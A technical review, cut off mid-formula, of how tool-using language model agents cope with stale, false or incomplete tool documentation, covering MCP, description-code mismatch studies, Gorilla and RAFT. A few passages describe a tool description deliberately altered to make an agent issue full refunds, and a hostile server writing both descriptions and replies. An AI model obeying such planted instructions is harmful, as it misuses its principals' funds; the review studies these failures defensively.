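# Robustness of tool-using language model agents to wrong or outdated tool documentation

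## How agents use tool documentation and how it goes wrong

A language model agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task by calling other software, for example to look up an order, book a meeting or send a payment. Each piece of software the model can call is a tool. The model does not see the tool's code, so it relies on tool documentation, which is everything the prompt contains about the tool: its name, a description in ordinary language, any usage examples, and a machine-readable schema that lists the tool's arguments, their types and which are required.

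Tool documentation can be wrong because a programmer renamed an argument without updating the page, or described a feature that nobody finished. Occasionally, someone edits a description to steer the agent. In each case, the documentation does not match the deployed interface, meaning the names, arguments, units and response formats that the server currently uses. An agent is robust to such errors if it still completes the task, or at least stops before it does damage. It must also keep following correct documentation, since an agent that ignored all documentation would make many wrong calls.

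### The agent loop

Take a shop whose customer-service agent has a refund tool, `create_refund(payment_id, amount)`. A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken and asks for $25 back. The agent then goes through a loop:

1. The user's request enters the prompt.
2. The software around the model adds the documentation of the available tools, or of a few that it has picked out as relevant.
3. The model writes a call: the tool's name, the identifier of the payment, and an amount.
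4. The server runs the call and replies with a result or an error message.
5. The reply goes into the prompt, and the model decides what comes next: another call, a question to the customer, or a final answer.

Many agents run this loop over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language model applications to outside software. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024, according to *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh, 2026), which also describes its parts. The host is the application the user has open, such as a chat program or a code editor. It runs one or more clients, each of which maintains a connection to one server, a separate program that offers tools. When the MCP project announced the July 2026 revision of the standard, it put downloads of its main development kits at close to half a billion a month (Model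 Context Protocol, 2026).

In MCP, the client asks the server for its list of tools. Each entry contains a name, a description and an input schema, and may also contain an output schema, which describes the form of the reply, and annotations, which give hints about the tool's behaviour. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, represent a tool as a name, description, schema and implementation, and point out that the model has access to only the first three. This is true however the software selects tools for the prompt, so a wrong description can cause errors in both selecting a tool and calling it.

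Not all error messages reach the model. Model Context Protocol's specification page *Tools* (2026) distinguishes two kinds. A protocol error is a problem with the request itself, such as a call to a tool that doesn't exist, and clients can choose whether to pass it on to the model. A tool execution error is a problem such as a date in the wrong format or a value out of range, and clients should pass it on so that the model can correct itself and retry. So if the shop renames an argument, the model will probably see the error, but if the shop renames the tool, whether the model sees the error depends on the client.

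Fine-tuning is one of three sources of the model's behaviour in this loop, which later sections treat separately. It trains a finished model further on examples of the wanted behaviour, here requests paired with documentation and good calls, and changes the model's weights. Fine-tuning is static when the documentation matches the deployed interface in every example, so the model never trains on wrong documentation.

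In retrieval, a search component compares the request with a large store of documents and adds the best matches to the prompt, without changing the model's weights. This lets an agent work with more tools than a prompt can hold. The shop can correct a retrieved page in a minute, but the search component can also fetch the wrong page.

Model memory is information stored in the model's weights rather than supplied in the prompt. A model trained on thousands of payment programs can often write a plausible refund call without documentation, but the interface may have changed since the training data was collected.

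### Five ways for a refund to go wrong

When an agent needs to issue a refund, the search component may return the wrong page, such as one for the invoicing tool `create_invoice(customer_id, amount)`. A page like this, which is accurate but doesn't help with the task, is called a distractor. The agent may then bill the customer who asked for a refund, or make up a refund call from memory.

The shop has renamed the `payment_id` parameter to `charge_id`. Its documentation page, which was correct last year, still uses the old name and is now a stale document. When the agent sends `payment_id`, the server rejects the call. This is a reported failure, the least harmful kind, because the agent receives an error message showing that something is wrong.

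*A wrong unit.* The page gives the amount in dollars, but the server reads it in cents. To refund $25, the agent sends 25, and the server refunds $0.25. There is no error message because 25 is a valid amount. Here a false document causes a silent failure, and the customer may be the first to notice.

The documentation is incomplete if the server requires a third argument, `reason`, that the page leaves out. A server that validates its input will reject the call, and how quickly the agent recovers depends on whether the error message identifies the missing field or only reports a bad request.

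The tool description is misleading because someone has deliberately changed it to instruct the agent to refund the full payment, whatever the customer asked for. The server pays the refund because the request is well-formed.

These labels overlap, because a stale page usually contains something untrue and so is also false. It still helps to know that a page is stale, because its outdated information was once correct and may also appear in old code examples, old forum answers and the model's own memory.

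### Four sources of evidence

To catch any of these errors, an agent has four sources to compare: the document, the model's memory, other documents, and the server's replies. Each source is useful for catching different errors.

| Error | The document itself | Model memory | Other documents | The server's replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distractor: invoicing page | Yes: nothing on the page concerns refunds | A little: the model may expect a refund tool to exist | Yes, if the right page is among them | Rarely: a valid invoice call succeeds |
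| Stale: old argument name | No | Only if the training data includes the new name | Yes: a changelog or a newer page | Yes: the call fails with a message |
| False: dollars for cents | Only if an example on the page contradicts the text | Perhaps: payment services often count in cents | Perhaps: the page of a related payment tool | Not by an error, but a reply that repeats the amount can reveal it |
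| Incomplete: missing `reason` | No | Perhaps, if the model knows the tool | Perhaps: a record of earlier calls that worked | Yes, if the message names the field |
| Misleading: altered description | Sometimes: an odd instruction stands out | Perhaps, if the model knows the original | Yes: an unaltered copy from elsewhere | Rarely: the server carries out the call |

No single source of evidence in the table reveals every documentation error. The server's replies are the best evidence that a page is stale or incomplete, because the server checks the details that the page gets wrong. They help little with wrong units. A schema can require `amount` to be a number, but both 25 and 2,500 meet that requirement. Units are often given in free text that no validator checks. For example, the Model Context Protocol specification describes a weather tool whose temperature field has type "number", with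 the word "celsius" only in the field's description.

Agreement between sources can also mislead an agent when the sources aren't independent. Suppose the model learned the refund tool from last year's page. Its memory then matches the outdated document in the prompt, so two of the four sources contain the same wrong argument name, but both come from the same page. The same problem arises when someone has pasted one document's text into another. It is worse when the server is hostile, because whoever controls the server can write both the tool's description and its replies.

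Calling a tool to find out how it behaves also carries risk, because a trial refund moves real money. Looking up the payment afterwards is a safer way to find out that $0.25 was refunded, but by then the money has already left the account. MCP has optional annotations that mark a tool as read-only or destructive, which would help an agent decide what it can safely try. However, *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) found no annotations on 1,626 of 2,766 tools (58.8%). Clients must also treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

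Agents can also make the opposite mistake, called false rejection, by ignoring documentation that is correct. For example, a model that strongly remembers a tool taking amounts in dollars might ignore a page that correctly asks for cents. Any training that teaches agents to doubt documentation has to account for this mistake too.

### How often descriptions and code disagree

The best measurement so far comes from *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026), which covers servers written in Python. Of the 19,200 tools extracted from 2,214 servers, 1,907 (9.93%) had descriptions that were inconsistent with their code, and 775 servers (35.00%) had at least one such tool.

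Their definition has two halves. Let $\Phi_{claim}$ be the functionality that the description claims and $\Phi_{act}$ the functionality that the code has, and let $\Psi_{claim}$ and $\Psi_{act}$ be the claimed and actual effects on the surroundings, such as files written or data sent. A tool is inconsistent if

$$\Phi_{claim} \neq \Phi_{act} \quad \text{or} \quad \Psi_{act} \nsubseteq \Psi_{claim}.$$

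Functionality has to match in both directions. For effects, the only fault is an effect that the description leaves out.

Seven types follow from this, and the study illustrates them with a file-search tool. Four concern functionality:

- Undeclared: the page offers a search of local files, and the code searches cloud storage as well.
- Overclaimed: the page offers local and cloud search, and the code does only the local part.
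- Misclaimed: the page offers a search, and the code deletes the file.
- Ambiguous: the page offers to "process local files", which could mean almost anything.

The other three are side effects that the page omits: heavy use of resources (the tool first indexes the whole disk), a lasting change to the system (it opens up the folder's permissions), and a data leak (it uploads the user's query). Functionality accounts for 75.2% of the cases and side effects for 24.8%. Overclaiming is the most common type, at 35.40%. In the terms of the refund example, most of these documents are false or incomplete.

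The researchers built DCIChecker to detect mismatches between tool descriptions and code by analyzing source code, without running the tools. It locates each tool in the code and extracts its name, schema and description. It then follows function calls within the project to a depth of three, collecting helper functions and sensitive operations such as network requests. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compares the description with the collected code twice, prompted once to judge whether they are consistent and once to judge whether they are inconsistent. If the two answers differ, even just on the type of inconsistency, the model gets a third prompt to weigh the reasons given for each and decide.

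Test results support asking two questions. On 400 real pairs with human labels, the first prompt alone found only 47.21% of the inconsistencies. The second found all of them, but about a fifth of the pairs it flagged were consistent. With the full procedure, 96.00% of the flagged pairs were inconsistent (precision), and 97.46% of the inconsistencies were found (recall). On test cases that the researchers made by altering consistent pairs, the procedure did well on six of the types of inconsistency but worse on ambiguous descriptions, where it found 26 of 40.

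That recall figure may be too high for the full dataset. The researchers sampled 200 pairs that the detector had flagged and 200 that it had passed, had two people check each pair, and found 8 false alarms and 5 misses. In the full dataset, however, the detector passed about eight times as many pairs as it flagged. If it also missed 5 in every 200 of those, it missed some 380 inconsistencies, and its recall was about 83%. This estimate is rough because it rests on only five misses, but it suggests that the published rate of inconsistencies is more likely too low than too high.

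The denominator also lowers the reported rate. It includes all 19,200 tools, but 2,170 of them had no description, so the detector had nothing to compare. Among the 17,030 tools it audited, the rate is 11.20%. The study does not count a missing description as an inconsistency, though an agent that has to call a tool without a description is hardly better off than one given an inconsistent description.

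Shi and colleagues compared tool descriptions with code but did not measure how often agents then failed, so their results don't show that one tool call in ten fails. Many mismatches don't prevent the task from being completed. For example, one server in their collection has a tool that saves generated code to a file and also changes the file's permissions, which the description doesn't mention. Other mismatches are serious. The description of a tool for a trading exchange says the user must confirm each order, but the code submits the order immediately. Another tool is described as providing weather forecasts, but its code queries exchange rates.

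Servers with three or more bad tools make up 8.27% of the collection but account for 60.30% of the cases, so an agent's exposure depends heavily on which servers its owner connects.

The study also leaves out some of the errors in the refund example. It compares a description with the code beside it at one moment, so it cannot detect when a client is still using last week's copy of the tool list. MCP permits such copies. Since July 2026 a server's tool list has included a limit on how long clients may keep it (five minutes in the specification's example), and a server should notify subscribed clients when the list changes. None of the study's seven types covers the meaning of an argument, so it is hard to tell how many dollars-for-cents errors are among the 1,907. Wang and colleagues' count is more useful here. Of the 10,831 servers they examined, 3,449 had wrong parameter meanings and 3,093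 lacked a description of what the tool returns.

Automatic schema checks probably wouldn't catch all of these errors. Afsar drew 400 servers at random from the official MCP registry and tried to start each one. Only 195 ran, and none of their 2,766 tools had a fatal error in its schema. So real schemas are well formed, at least on servers that start. But the refund tool's schema would pass the same test, even though the unit is wrong and the refund would be a hundred times too small.

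It is less clear how many descriptions are stale, meaning that they were once right and are now wrong. Afsar cites a study by Bharti that followed 19,099 servers for about 89 days and found that only 8.6% rewrote their descriptions. That could mean that most tools didn't change, or that they changed and their descriptions weren't updated. Finding out which would also require the history of the code.

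### What developers report

Bug reports cover only problems that somebody noticed. Taraghi and colleagues started with 3,282 bug reports from 279 projects that implement MCP servers, narrowed them to the 407 that concern MCP itself, and sorted these by hand into a taxonomy. They assigned 419 labels in total because some reports describe more than one fault.

The faults closest to documentation are a modest part of it:

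| Fault | Labels (of 419) |
|---|---|
| The declared schema does not fit the inputs that the tool receives | 14 |
| Mismatched or outdated tool interface, or arguments parsed wrongly | 7 |
| Tool registered wrongly, for example with a faulty name or schema | 16 |
| Tool registered properly, but clients do not see it | 3 |
| Faults in README files, tutorials and example code | 29 |

Registration faults can leave a tool in the server's code but missing from the list that the client receives, or listed in an unusable form. Unlike in the refund example, the agent then has no correct document to find, and the closest match available may be a distractor. In a survey of 41 people who work with MCP, 31.58% of the answers on severity rated discovery and registration faults as critical, the highest share for any fault type.

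Two smaller groups of labels match failures already described. Five labels cover silent failures in which a tool logs an operation as successful though it did not have the intended effect. Another four cover malformed, incomplete or outdated calls by the language model, including some that did not fit the tool's current interface. An agent can produce an outdated call from memory even when the documentation it is given is correct.

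These counts are weak evidence of how often each fault occurs in use. When the server rejects an argument, it returns an error message that a developer can paste into a bug report. A mistaken refund of $0.25 produces a receipt, so it goes unreported unless someone compares the receipt with the request. Silent failures are therefore probably more common than their share of the labels (five in 419). The same bias affects any training signal an agent takes only from error messages.

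## Fine-tuning on API documents: correct ones only, or with distractors

The most direct way to teach a model to use tool documentation is to put the correct document into every training prompt and train the model to write the correct call. *Gorilla* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) did this with LLaMA-7B, a small open model from Meta. A year later, several of the same Berkeley researchers introduced Retrieval-Augmented Fine-Tuning (RAFT), which adds irrelevant documents to the training prompts so that the model also has to learn to ignore them. Both methods are static fine-tuning, since every document describes its own tool correctly.

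### Gorilla's data, prompts and scoring

Gorilla writes calls to APIs (application programming interfaces), which let one program use another. Every API in the study loads a pretrained machine learning model from one of three public collections, Torch Hub, TensorFlow Hub or HuggingFace. For example, if a user asks for something that sorts photographs by what they show, the right answer might be `torch.hub.load('pytorch/vision', 'densenet121', pretrained=True)`, which names a repository and a model in it.

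The researchers built a benchmark, APIBench, from the collections' web pages. They turned each page into a structured document with ten fields, including a description, the arguments, example code, performance figures and the call itself. This gave them 94 documents for Torch Hub, 626 for TensorFlow Hub and 925 for HuggingFace, where they kept only the 20 most downloaded models in each category. GPT-4 then wrote ten requests for each document, under instructions not to name the API. The researchers set aside a tenth of the HuggingFace requests and a fifth of the others for testing. They split the data by request, not by API, so the test set consists mostly of new requests for APIs that also appear in the training data.

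Patil and colleagues trained two versions of the model. The request-only model trained on pairs of requests and answers. The document-trained model trained on the same pairs, but each request ended with the words "Use this API documentation for reference:" followed by the correct document.

In one of their printed training examples, a user wants to detect pedestrians and cars in a street scene. The document's call field contains `torch.hub.load(repo_or_dir='datvuthanh/hybridnets', model='hybridnets', pretrained=True)`, and the target answer is the same line with two argument names dropped. A model that learns to copy the call field will do well on every such example without learning which API detects pedestrians or checking that the document suits the request.

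To score an answer, a program parses the code into an abstract syntax tree, which puts the function's name and each argument on separate branches, and looks for the same branches in the APIBench data. For Torch Hub, it compares the function, the repository and the model name, and skips optional arguments such as `pretrained`. The answer is correct if the call matches the API that the request needs, wrong if it matches another API in the data, and a hallucination, meaning that the model invented the call, if it matches nothing.

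The scoring program never runs the call. Patil, Zhang and colleagues checked it by hand for the version of *Gorilla* published at NeurIPS in 2024. Human checkers and the program both counted 78 of 100 random outputs as naming the right API. When the researchers ran the code, 72 of the 100 worked, and they attributed the difference of six to causes outside the API call, such as bugs in the surrounding code. The program is therefore good at recognising an API, but its answer key comes from the same documents that the model reads. If one of those documents were stale and the model copied the outdated call, the program would mark it as correct.

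### Scores with the right page, the wrong page and no page

Patil and colleagues tested both versions with four kinds of prompt. One had no document. Two had the top result of a search: either BM25, which ranks pages by the words they share with the request and gives rare words more weight, or GPT-Index, which uses an OpenAI language model. The last had the correct document. The scores are percentages of correct calls:

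| Document in the test prompt | Torch Hub | HuggingFace | TensorFlow Hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Document-trained model** | | | |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top BM25 result | 40.32 | 17.04 | 41.89 |
| Top GPT-Index result | 61.82 | 47.46 | 64.96 |
| Correct document | 67.20 | 91.26 | 94.16 |
| **Request-only model** | | | |
| None | 59.13 | 71.68 | 83.79 |
| Top BM25 result | 37.63 | 11.28 | 34.30 |
| Top GPT-Index result | 60.21 | 28.10 | 52.40 |
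| Correct document | 54.83 | 45.58 | 82.91 |

The zeros are the most informative numbers here. Without a document, the document-trained model does no better than the original LLaMA-7B, which also scores 0 on all three sets. During training it had to write thousands of correct calls, yet it can't produce any of them from memory. The likely reason is that fine-tuning changes a model's weights only as far as the model predicts the target answer badly. Once the model can copy the call from the prompt, its predictions are nearly perfect, and little pressure remains to memorise anything. (Some of the collapse may also come from the unfamiliar form of the prompt, since this model never saw a request without a document in training.)

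The model's errors with BM25 support the same conclusion. On Torch Hub, HuggingFace and TensorFlow Hub, 55.37%, 76.55% and 55.32% of its answers call a real but wrong API, and only 4.30%, 6.42% and 2.77% call an invented one. With no document, 100%, 99.67% and 100% of its answers call an invented API. Since the model almost never names a real API without a document, it has almost certainly taken the real but wrong names from the retrieved pages. Patil and colleagues don't report how often the wrong call was the one on the retrieved page, so their results don't confirm this directly.

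If the model simply copied, it should be nearly perfect on Torch Hub when given the correct document, but it makes a wrong call on 32.79% of requests. The test is probably at fault, because GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude make wrong calls at almost the same rate in the same condition (32.08%, 33.33% and 32.79%).

Models that weren't trained on documents also copy from wrong pages. GPT-3.5, which the researchers did not fine-tune, sees its score on Torch Hub fall from 48.38% to 38.17% when its prompt includes the BM25 result, and more than half of its calls then go to a wrong API. But GPT-3.5 still has an alternative to copying, which document training seems to remove while leaving the copying habit in place.

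The request-only model has the opposite weakness. It does well without documents, but adding any document to the prompt, even the correct one, can lower its score. On HuggingFace, the correct document lowers the score from 71.68% to 45.58% and raises the share of invented calls from 10.95% to 52.77%. (The paper's text describes this as a gain of 0.97 points, which contradicts its table.) An irrelevant document retrieved by BM25 lowers the score to 11.28%. Static fine-tuning on calls alone therefore doesn't train the model to ignore documents it doesn't need.

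A further test used the Torch Hub models with published accuracy figures and added a minimum accuracy to each request. Gorilla met the requirement 47.88% of the time without a document, 30.28% with the top BM25 result, 26.76% with the top GPT-Index result, and 67.60% with the correct document. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also did worse with a search result than without a document. The documents include a performance field, so in many cases a careful reader could have seen from the prompt that the retrieved page didn't meet the request.

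### How good the search has to be

The scores imply a rule of thumb for anyone choosing between the two kinds of training. Let $r$ be the share of requests for which the search finds the correct document, and $a$ the document-trained model's accuracy when it has that document. If the model copies whatever it gets, every wrong document produces a wrong call, so

$$\text{accuracy} = r \times a.$$

The request-only model scores $m$ without any document, so document training is worth it only if $r > m/a$. Dividing the accuracy with each search method by $a$ also estimates how often that method found the right page, which Patil and colleagues don't report.

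| | Torch Hub | HuggingFace | TensorFlow Hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search must find the right page for | 88% | 79% | 89% |
| BM25 probably found it for | 60% | 19% | 44% |
| GPT-Index probably found it for | 92% | 52% | 69% |

Only GPT-Index on Torch Hub gives higher accuracy than training and using the model without documents, and the gain is less than three points. In 2023 the researchers wrote that leaving documents out of both stages might be preferable when no good search is available. In the 2024 version of the paper, they report the same scores but recommend training with documents.

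This comparison favours the request-only model, because no API changed between training and testing. If a share $c$ of the calls had changed and the documents were up to date, that model would get at most $(1-c)m$, and the threshold would fall in proportion. With 40% of the HuggingFace calls changed, the search would have to be right only 47% of the time, which GPT-Index probably manages. So document training becomes more attractive the faster the tools change, as long as the documents are current.

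These numbers are not very precise. The researchers ran each experiment with a language model only once. In the 2024 version, a separate comparison with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gives Gorilla 75.80% on Torch Hub and 58.05% on HuggingFace without a document, but the main table gives 59.13% and 71.68%. Gaps of a few points are too small to support a conclusion, but the zeros and the large losses on HuggingFace can support one.

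### Adapting to a changed page

Patil and colleagues also claim that document training lets Gorilla adapt when documentation changes. Their evidence is one request tested with three versions of the documentation page. A user asks for a way to remove the background from an image. When the page lists the model `fcn_resnet50` in the `pytorch/vision` repository, Gorilla calls that model. When the page lists `fcn_resnet101`, a larger model, Gorilla calls that one instead. When the repository is changed to one belonging to NVIDIA, Gorilla uses the new repository.

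In each case they assume that the new page is true. They don't report running the new calls, or whether NVIDIA's repository offers a model of that name. What the examples demonstrate is that the answer follows the page, and whether that is good depends on something outside the prompt. The refund tool from the earlier examples makes this plain. Say that the model learned the argument name `payment_id` in training:

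| The page gives | The server accepts | Model that obeys the page | Model that trusts its memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| `payment_id` | `payment_id` | Right | Right |
| `charge_id` | `charge_id` | Right | Wrong |
| `payment_id` | `charge_id` | Wrong | Wrong |
| `charge_id` | `payment_id` | Wrong | Right |

Gorilla's examples all belong in the second row, where the interface has changed and someone has updated the documentation. The documentation is outdated in the third row and false in the fourth. A model that always follows the documentation passes the second row and fails the fourth.

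Training can't fix this if the model has only the page and its memory to go on. The prompt and the memory are identical in the second and fourth rows, so the model must give the same answer in both, and one of the two will be wrong. To show that a model can judge a page, an experiment would need both cases and further evidence that distinguishes them, such as a changelog or a reply from the server.

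In the 2024 version of the paper, Patil and colleagues make a stronger claim. They say that search results are often wrong, and that pairing "potentially incorrect documentation" in the prompt with the right answer teaches the model to "judge" the retriever. If the page is irrelevant, the model is supposed to fall back on what it learned in training. This method is sensible and close to RAFT's. But in the experiment they report, they still train the model on the correct document every time, and the scores are the same as in 2023. The model scores 0 without a document, so it cannot be falling back on what it learned in training.

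They also give an example of a page that Gorilla would reject. If the page proposed a version of the image model built on ResNet-60, they write, Gorilla would have low confidence in it and return to ResNet-50, because it had not seen a ResNet-60 in training. They explain Gorilla's acceptance of the ResNet-101 page in a similar way, since it had seen ResNet-101 in other models. They give no confidence values and no count of such cases. Even if the example is accurate, it describes a test of whether the names on a page are familiar. Gorilla would reject a correct page about a new ResNet-60, and it would accept a false page as long as the names on it were well known.

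### RAFT's training mix

Zhang, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *RAFT*, started from a newer model, LLaMA2-7B, and changed what the training prompts contain. Let $Q$ be a question, $D^*$ the correct document, $D_1, \dots, D_k$ distractors, and $A^*$ the target answer. A share $P$ of the training examples includes the correct document, and the rest contains only distractors:

$$P: \quad Q + D^* + D_1 + \dots + D_k \rightarrow A^*$$

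$$1-P: \quad Q + D_1 + \dots + D_k \rightarrow A^*$$

Both lines have the same target. In the first kind of example, the model can find the answer by picking out the right document from the others. In the second kind, nothing in the prompt helps, so the model can reduce the training error only by memorising the answer, which the researchers say is the purpose. Gorilla's training with documents did not require the model to do either.

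The target answer also contains reasoning. GPT-4 received each question with its documents and known answer, and wrote a short explanation that quotes the relevant sentences word for word between special markers. In one example, the question is which city has the head office of the Oberoi family's hotel company. The explanation quotes one document to connect the family with the Oberoi Group and another to place the group's head office in Delhi. To quote a document, the fine-tuned model has to find the one that holds the answer before answering, which is probably why the quotations help.

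For the refund tool, the prompt in an example of the first kind would contain the `create_refund` page and four others, such as the invoicing page. The target would quote the line about `payment_id` and then give the call. An example of the second kind would leave out the refund page but keep the same target. Followed literally, the recipe therefore trains the model to quote a page that isn't in the prompt. Anyone who uses the quotations to trace an answer to its source should check that the quoted text is in the prompt.

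On three sets of general-knowledge questions (Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA), the researchers found that the best value of $P$ was 40%, 60% or 100%, depending on the set. Where 100% was best, examples without the correct document didn't help. The researchers did not repeat the search for $P$ on the API sets. In all these tests the prompt contained the correct document and four distractors, so the results don't measure performance when the correct document is missing, which is when the $1-P$ share ought to matter most.

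In a separate experiment, the researchers varied the number of distractors during training and tested with the top three search results. Training with the correct document alone often gave worse results than adding distractors. Three distractors worked best for Natural Questions and one for HotpotQA. The researchers used four in their main experiments.

### RAFT on the API sets

Zhang and colleagues tested RAFT on the three collections in APIBench, among other data. They compared it with a model that they had fine-tuned on requests without documents, and gave that model a test without retrieved pages and another with them. They also trained a version of RAFT without the reasoning:

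| | Torch Hub | HuggingFace | TensorFlow Hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned without documents, no pages in the test | 84.94 | 61.06 | 86.56 |
| The same model with retrieved pages | 82.80 | 42.59 | 60.29 |
| RAFT without reasoning, with retrieved pages | 86.56 | 59.07 | 83.21 |
| RAFT with retrieved pages | 84.95 | 74.00 | 86.86 |

Compared with the first row, RAFT gains 12.94 points on HuggingFace, 0.30 on TensorFlow Hub and 0.01 on Torch Hub. Its gain over the second row, the comparison the paper makes for HuggingFace, is as high as 31.41 points, but the second row is a weak baseline because the retrieved pages make that model worse on all three sets. If the test set is the same as Gorilla's, it contains a fifth of the Torch Hub requests, or about 190. One answer then changes the score by about half a point, so 84.94 and 84.95 are effectively the same score.

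On TensorFlow Hub, RAFT mainly prevents a loss. Retrieved pages lowered the ordinary fine-tuned model's score by 26.27 points but did not lower RAFT's. On Torch Hub there was little loss to prevent. Preventing a loss is still useful if an agent needs retrieval because it has too many tools to memorise or its tools change too often. But it is a weaker result than a general improvement in how well the model uses documents, which appears only on HuggingFace.

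The third row helps separate the effect of the mixed documents from that of the reasoning. Training on mixed documents alone recovers about 16 points on HuggingFace and 23 on TensorFlow Hub, which is most of what the ordinary model lost with retrieval, but neither score exceeds the one in the first row. Adding the reasoning raises the score by another 14.93 points on HuggingFace and 3.65 on TensorFlow Hub, and lowers it by 1.61 on Torch Hub.

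*RAFT* also compares its model with GPT-3.5, reporting that GPT-3.5 scores 29.08% on HuggingFace when given retrieved pages. The table in *Gorilla* gives the same figure, but it looks like a misprint because the shares of correct, wrong and invented calls in that row add up to only 81.73%. A bar chart in *Gorilla* gives 47.34%, which brings the total to 99.99%. The RAFT model's 74.00% is higher than either figure, but its lead is much smaller if the chart is right.

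Zhang and colleagues did not test RAFT without documents, so it isn't clear how much the model has memorized. It scored 74.00% on HuggingFace, far above the 47.46% that Gorilla reached with its better search method, which suggests that it has memorized a good deal. But if each RAFT prompt contained several search results and each Gorilla prompt only one, part of the gap could be because RAFT's prompts included the correct document more often.

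RAFT has two limits that matter more for an agent whose documentation may be wrong. First, its distractors are irrelevant rather than false, so the model learns to skip the invoicing page when the user wants a refund. Second, training rewards the model for finding, quoting and following the most relevant page, even though that could be a refund page with the wrong unit. Teaching the model to resist such pages would need other training data, such as examples with false documents or replies from the server.

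The other limit is that Zhang and colleagues test the model on the same collection of documents it trained on. They acknowledge this and contrast it with other work on fine-tuning for retrieval, where the test documents can be new. Through the $1-P$ examples, the model therefore memorizes the documents as they were at training time. If the shop renames `payment_id` and the search then misses the refund page, a RAFT-trained model falls back on the old name in its call. The RAFT experiments cover only the first row of the rename table, where page, server and memory all match.

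### Replications and successors

An early replication by Zhao, Cao and colleagues at Tsinghua University (2024), *An Empirical Study of Retrieval Augmented Generation with Chain-of-Thought*, used English and Chinese question-answering data and no APIs. Every training example contained the correct document ($P$ = 100%) and four distractors. On all their data sets, RAFT beat a model fine-tuned on questions and short answers alone, whether or not that model was given documents at test time.

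The results on HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, suggest that the distractors were not the main reason. With distractors in the test prompt, the ordinary fine-tuned model answered 27.40% of the questions exactly right, RAFT without reasoning 28.74%, and full RAFT 39.48%. Without distractors, the three models scored 45.26%, 52.38% and 54.20%. Distractors therefore lowered the ordinary model's score by about 18 points, that of RAFT without reasoning by about 24, and that of full RAFT by about 15. Training on distractors made a model more resistant to them only when the target answers included the reasoning.

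This differs from RAFT's own results on the API sets, where the mixed documents helped even without reasoning. An APIBench request needs one document, and the model can copy the answer from it, while a HotpotQA question may need two documents and an inference. A multi-step agent task is probably more like HotpotQA.

The comparison also doesn't show whether RAFT works because of the documents or the explanations it trains on. Zhao and colleagues trained their ordinary model on answers without explanations. A fairer comparison would train that model on the same explanations as RAFT, with no documents in the prompt.

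Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026), in *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, made that comparison with a larger and newer model, Gemma 4 31B. They used a multiple-choice exam in engineering fundamentals that the US nuclear regulator used to give reactor operators. A stronger model wrote step-by-step explanations for 3,577 practice questions. The researchers trained one model on the questions and explanations alone. They trained RAFT models on the same material with four handbook passages from the search added to each prompt, and kept all other settings the same. They then tested every model on 697 real exam questions with the same search.

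RAFT scored lower than plain fine-tuning with both ways the researchers cut the handbooks into passages. With fixed-length passages, plain fine-tuning scored 79.77% and RAFT 77.47%. With passages that followed the handbooks' own sections, the scores were 77.62% and 75.47%. Each gap amounts to about 15 questions. RAFT scored lower in all four combinations of reactor type and cutting method, which would happen by chance one time in 16 if the two methods were equally good. Hwang and colleagues therefore claim that RAFT does worse, but not by any particular amount.

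In this study, retrieved pages also helped the plain model, by 4.2 points with fixed-length passages and 2.0 with sections, whereas they had hurt performance on APIBench. RAFT therefore had little to gain here by preventing such harm. The researchers suggest that the search rarely returned anything distracting because their handbooks were so close to the subject of the exam. Model size may also matter, though the study doesn't test this.

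Hwang and colleagues put more weight on a flaw in their training data. The stronger model wrote its explanations using passages from a different search, so the RAFT models often saw one set of passages while learning to repeat claims from another. They suspect that this teaches a model to make confident statements that its documents don't support, and they propose measuring the overlap between the two sets. The original RAFT recipe deliberately creates the same mismatch in some examples by keeping the target answer and removing the correct document.

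Unlike RAFT, their version has no fixed $P$, because each prompt contains whatever the search ranked highest, and it doesn't require word-for-word quotes in the explanations. The test was also an exam rather than a set of tool calls. Even so, the result is a good reason to include plain fine-tuning on explanations as a baseline before crediting any gain to distractors.

A successor, *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (September 2026), sets $P$ at 70%, so 70% of the training prompts contain the correct passage and three distractors, and the other 30% contain four distractors. The distractors come from the system's own search, so the model trains on the search mistakes it will meet in use. The target answers also change. A teacher model, GPT-4o-mini, writes them from the supplied documents alone and must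 state explicitly when the documents don't settle the question.

With that change, the examples without a correct passage train the model to abstain, whereas RAFT's train it to answer from memory. Abstaining seems better for an agent that pays out refunds. If it can't find the refund page, it should look again or ask instead of sending a payment call from memory. However, it will also stop in cases where its memory was right.

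*Gorilla* and *RAFT* both deal with a single call or a single answer. *SimCRAFT* (2026) applies the method to agents that plan work in several steps, here the analysis of satellite and aerial images. The agent trains with standard operating procedures in its prompt, and the training data are disturbed with irrelevant context, as in RAFT, and with mutated parameters. A mutated parameter is closer to the errors in the refund example than any distractor, because it can leave the agent with a document about the right task that is wrong in one detail.

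## Fine-tuning on documents that contradict what the model knows

A distractor such as the invoicing page does not contradict anything the model remembers about refunds. A page about the refund tool itself can. Suppose the page gives the argument as `charge_id` and the model remembers `payment_id`. Whoever builds the training set has to decide which answer the model should learn to give, and there are three candidates:

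| Target answer | What it teaches | When it does harm |
|---|---|---|
| The page's answer: a call with `charge_id` | Obedience | The page is false |
| The remembered answer: a call with `payment_id` | Distrust | The shop really has renamed the argument |
| A flag or a question | Caution | The page was right, and the customer waits for nothing |

Trainers who know which call the server accepts can also set that call as the target in every example, so that the target matches the documentation in some examples and the model's memory in others. The model can learn from this only if the two kinds of example look different.

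### Knowledge-aware fine-tuning

In *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, Li, Rawat and colleagues (2022) describe knowledge-aware fine-tuning (KAFT), which trains a model to answer from a relevant passage even when it contradicts the model's memory, and to answer from memory when the passage is irrelevant. KAFT uses question-answering data, so its documents are short passages of general knowledge. A passage is relevant only if it logically implies an answer to the question, so a passage on the right subject that lacks the answer is irrelevant.

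Let $q$ be the question, $c$ the passage, $M$ the original model and $M'$ the fine-tuned one. The training goals are

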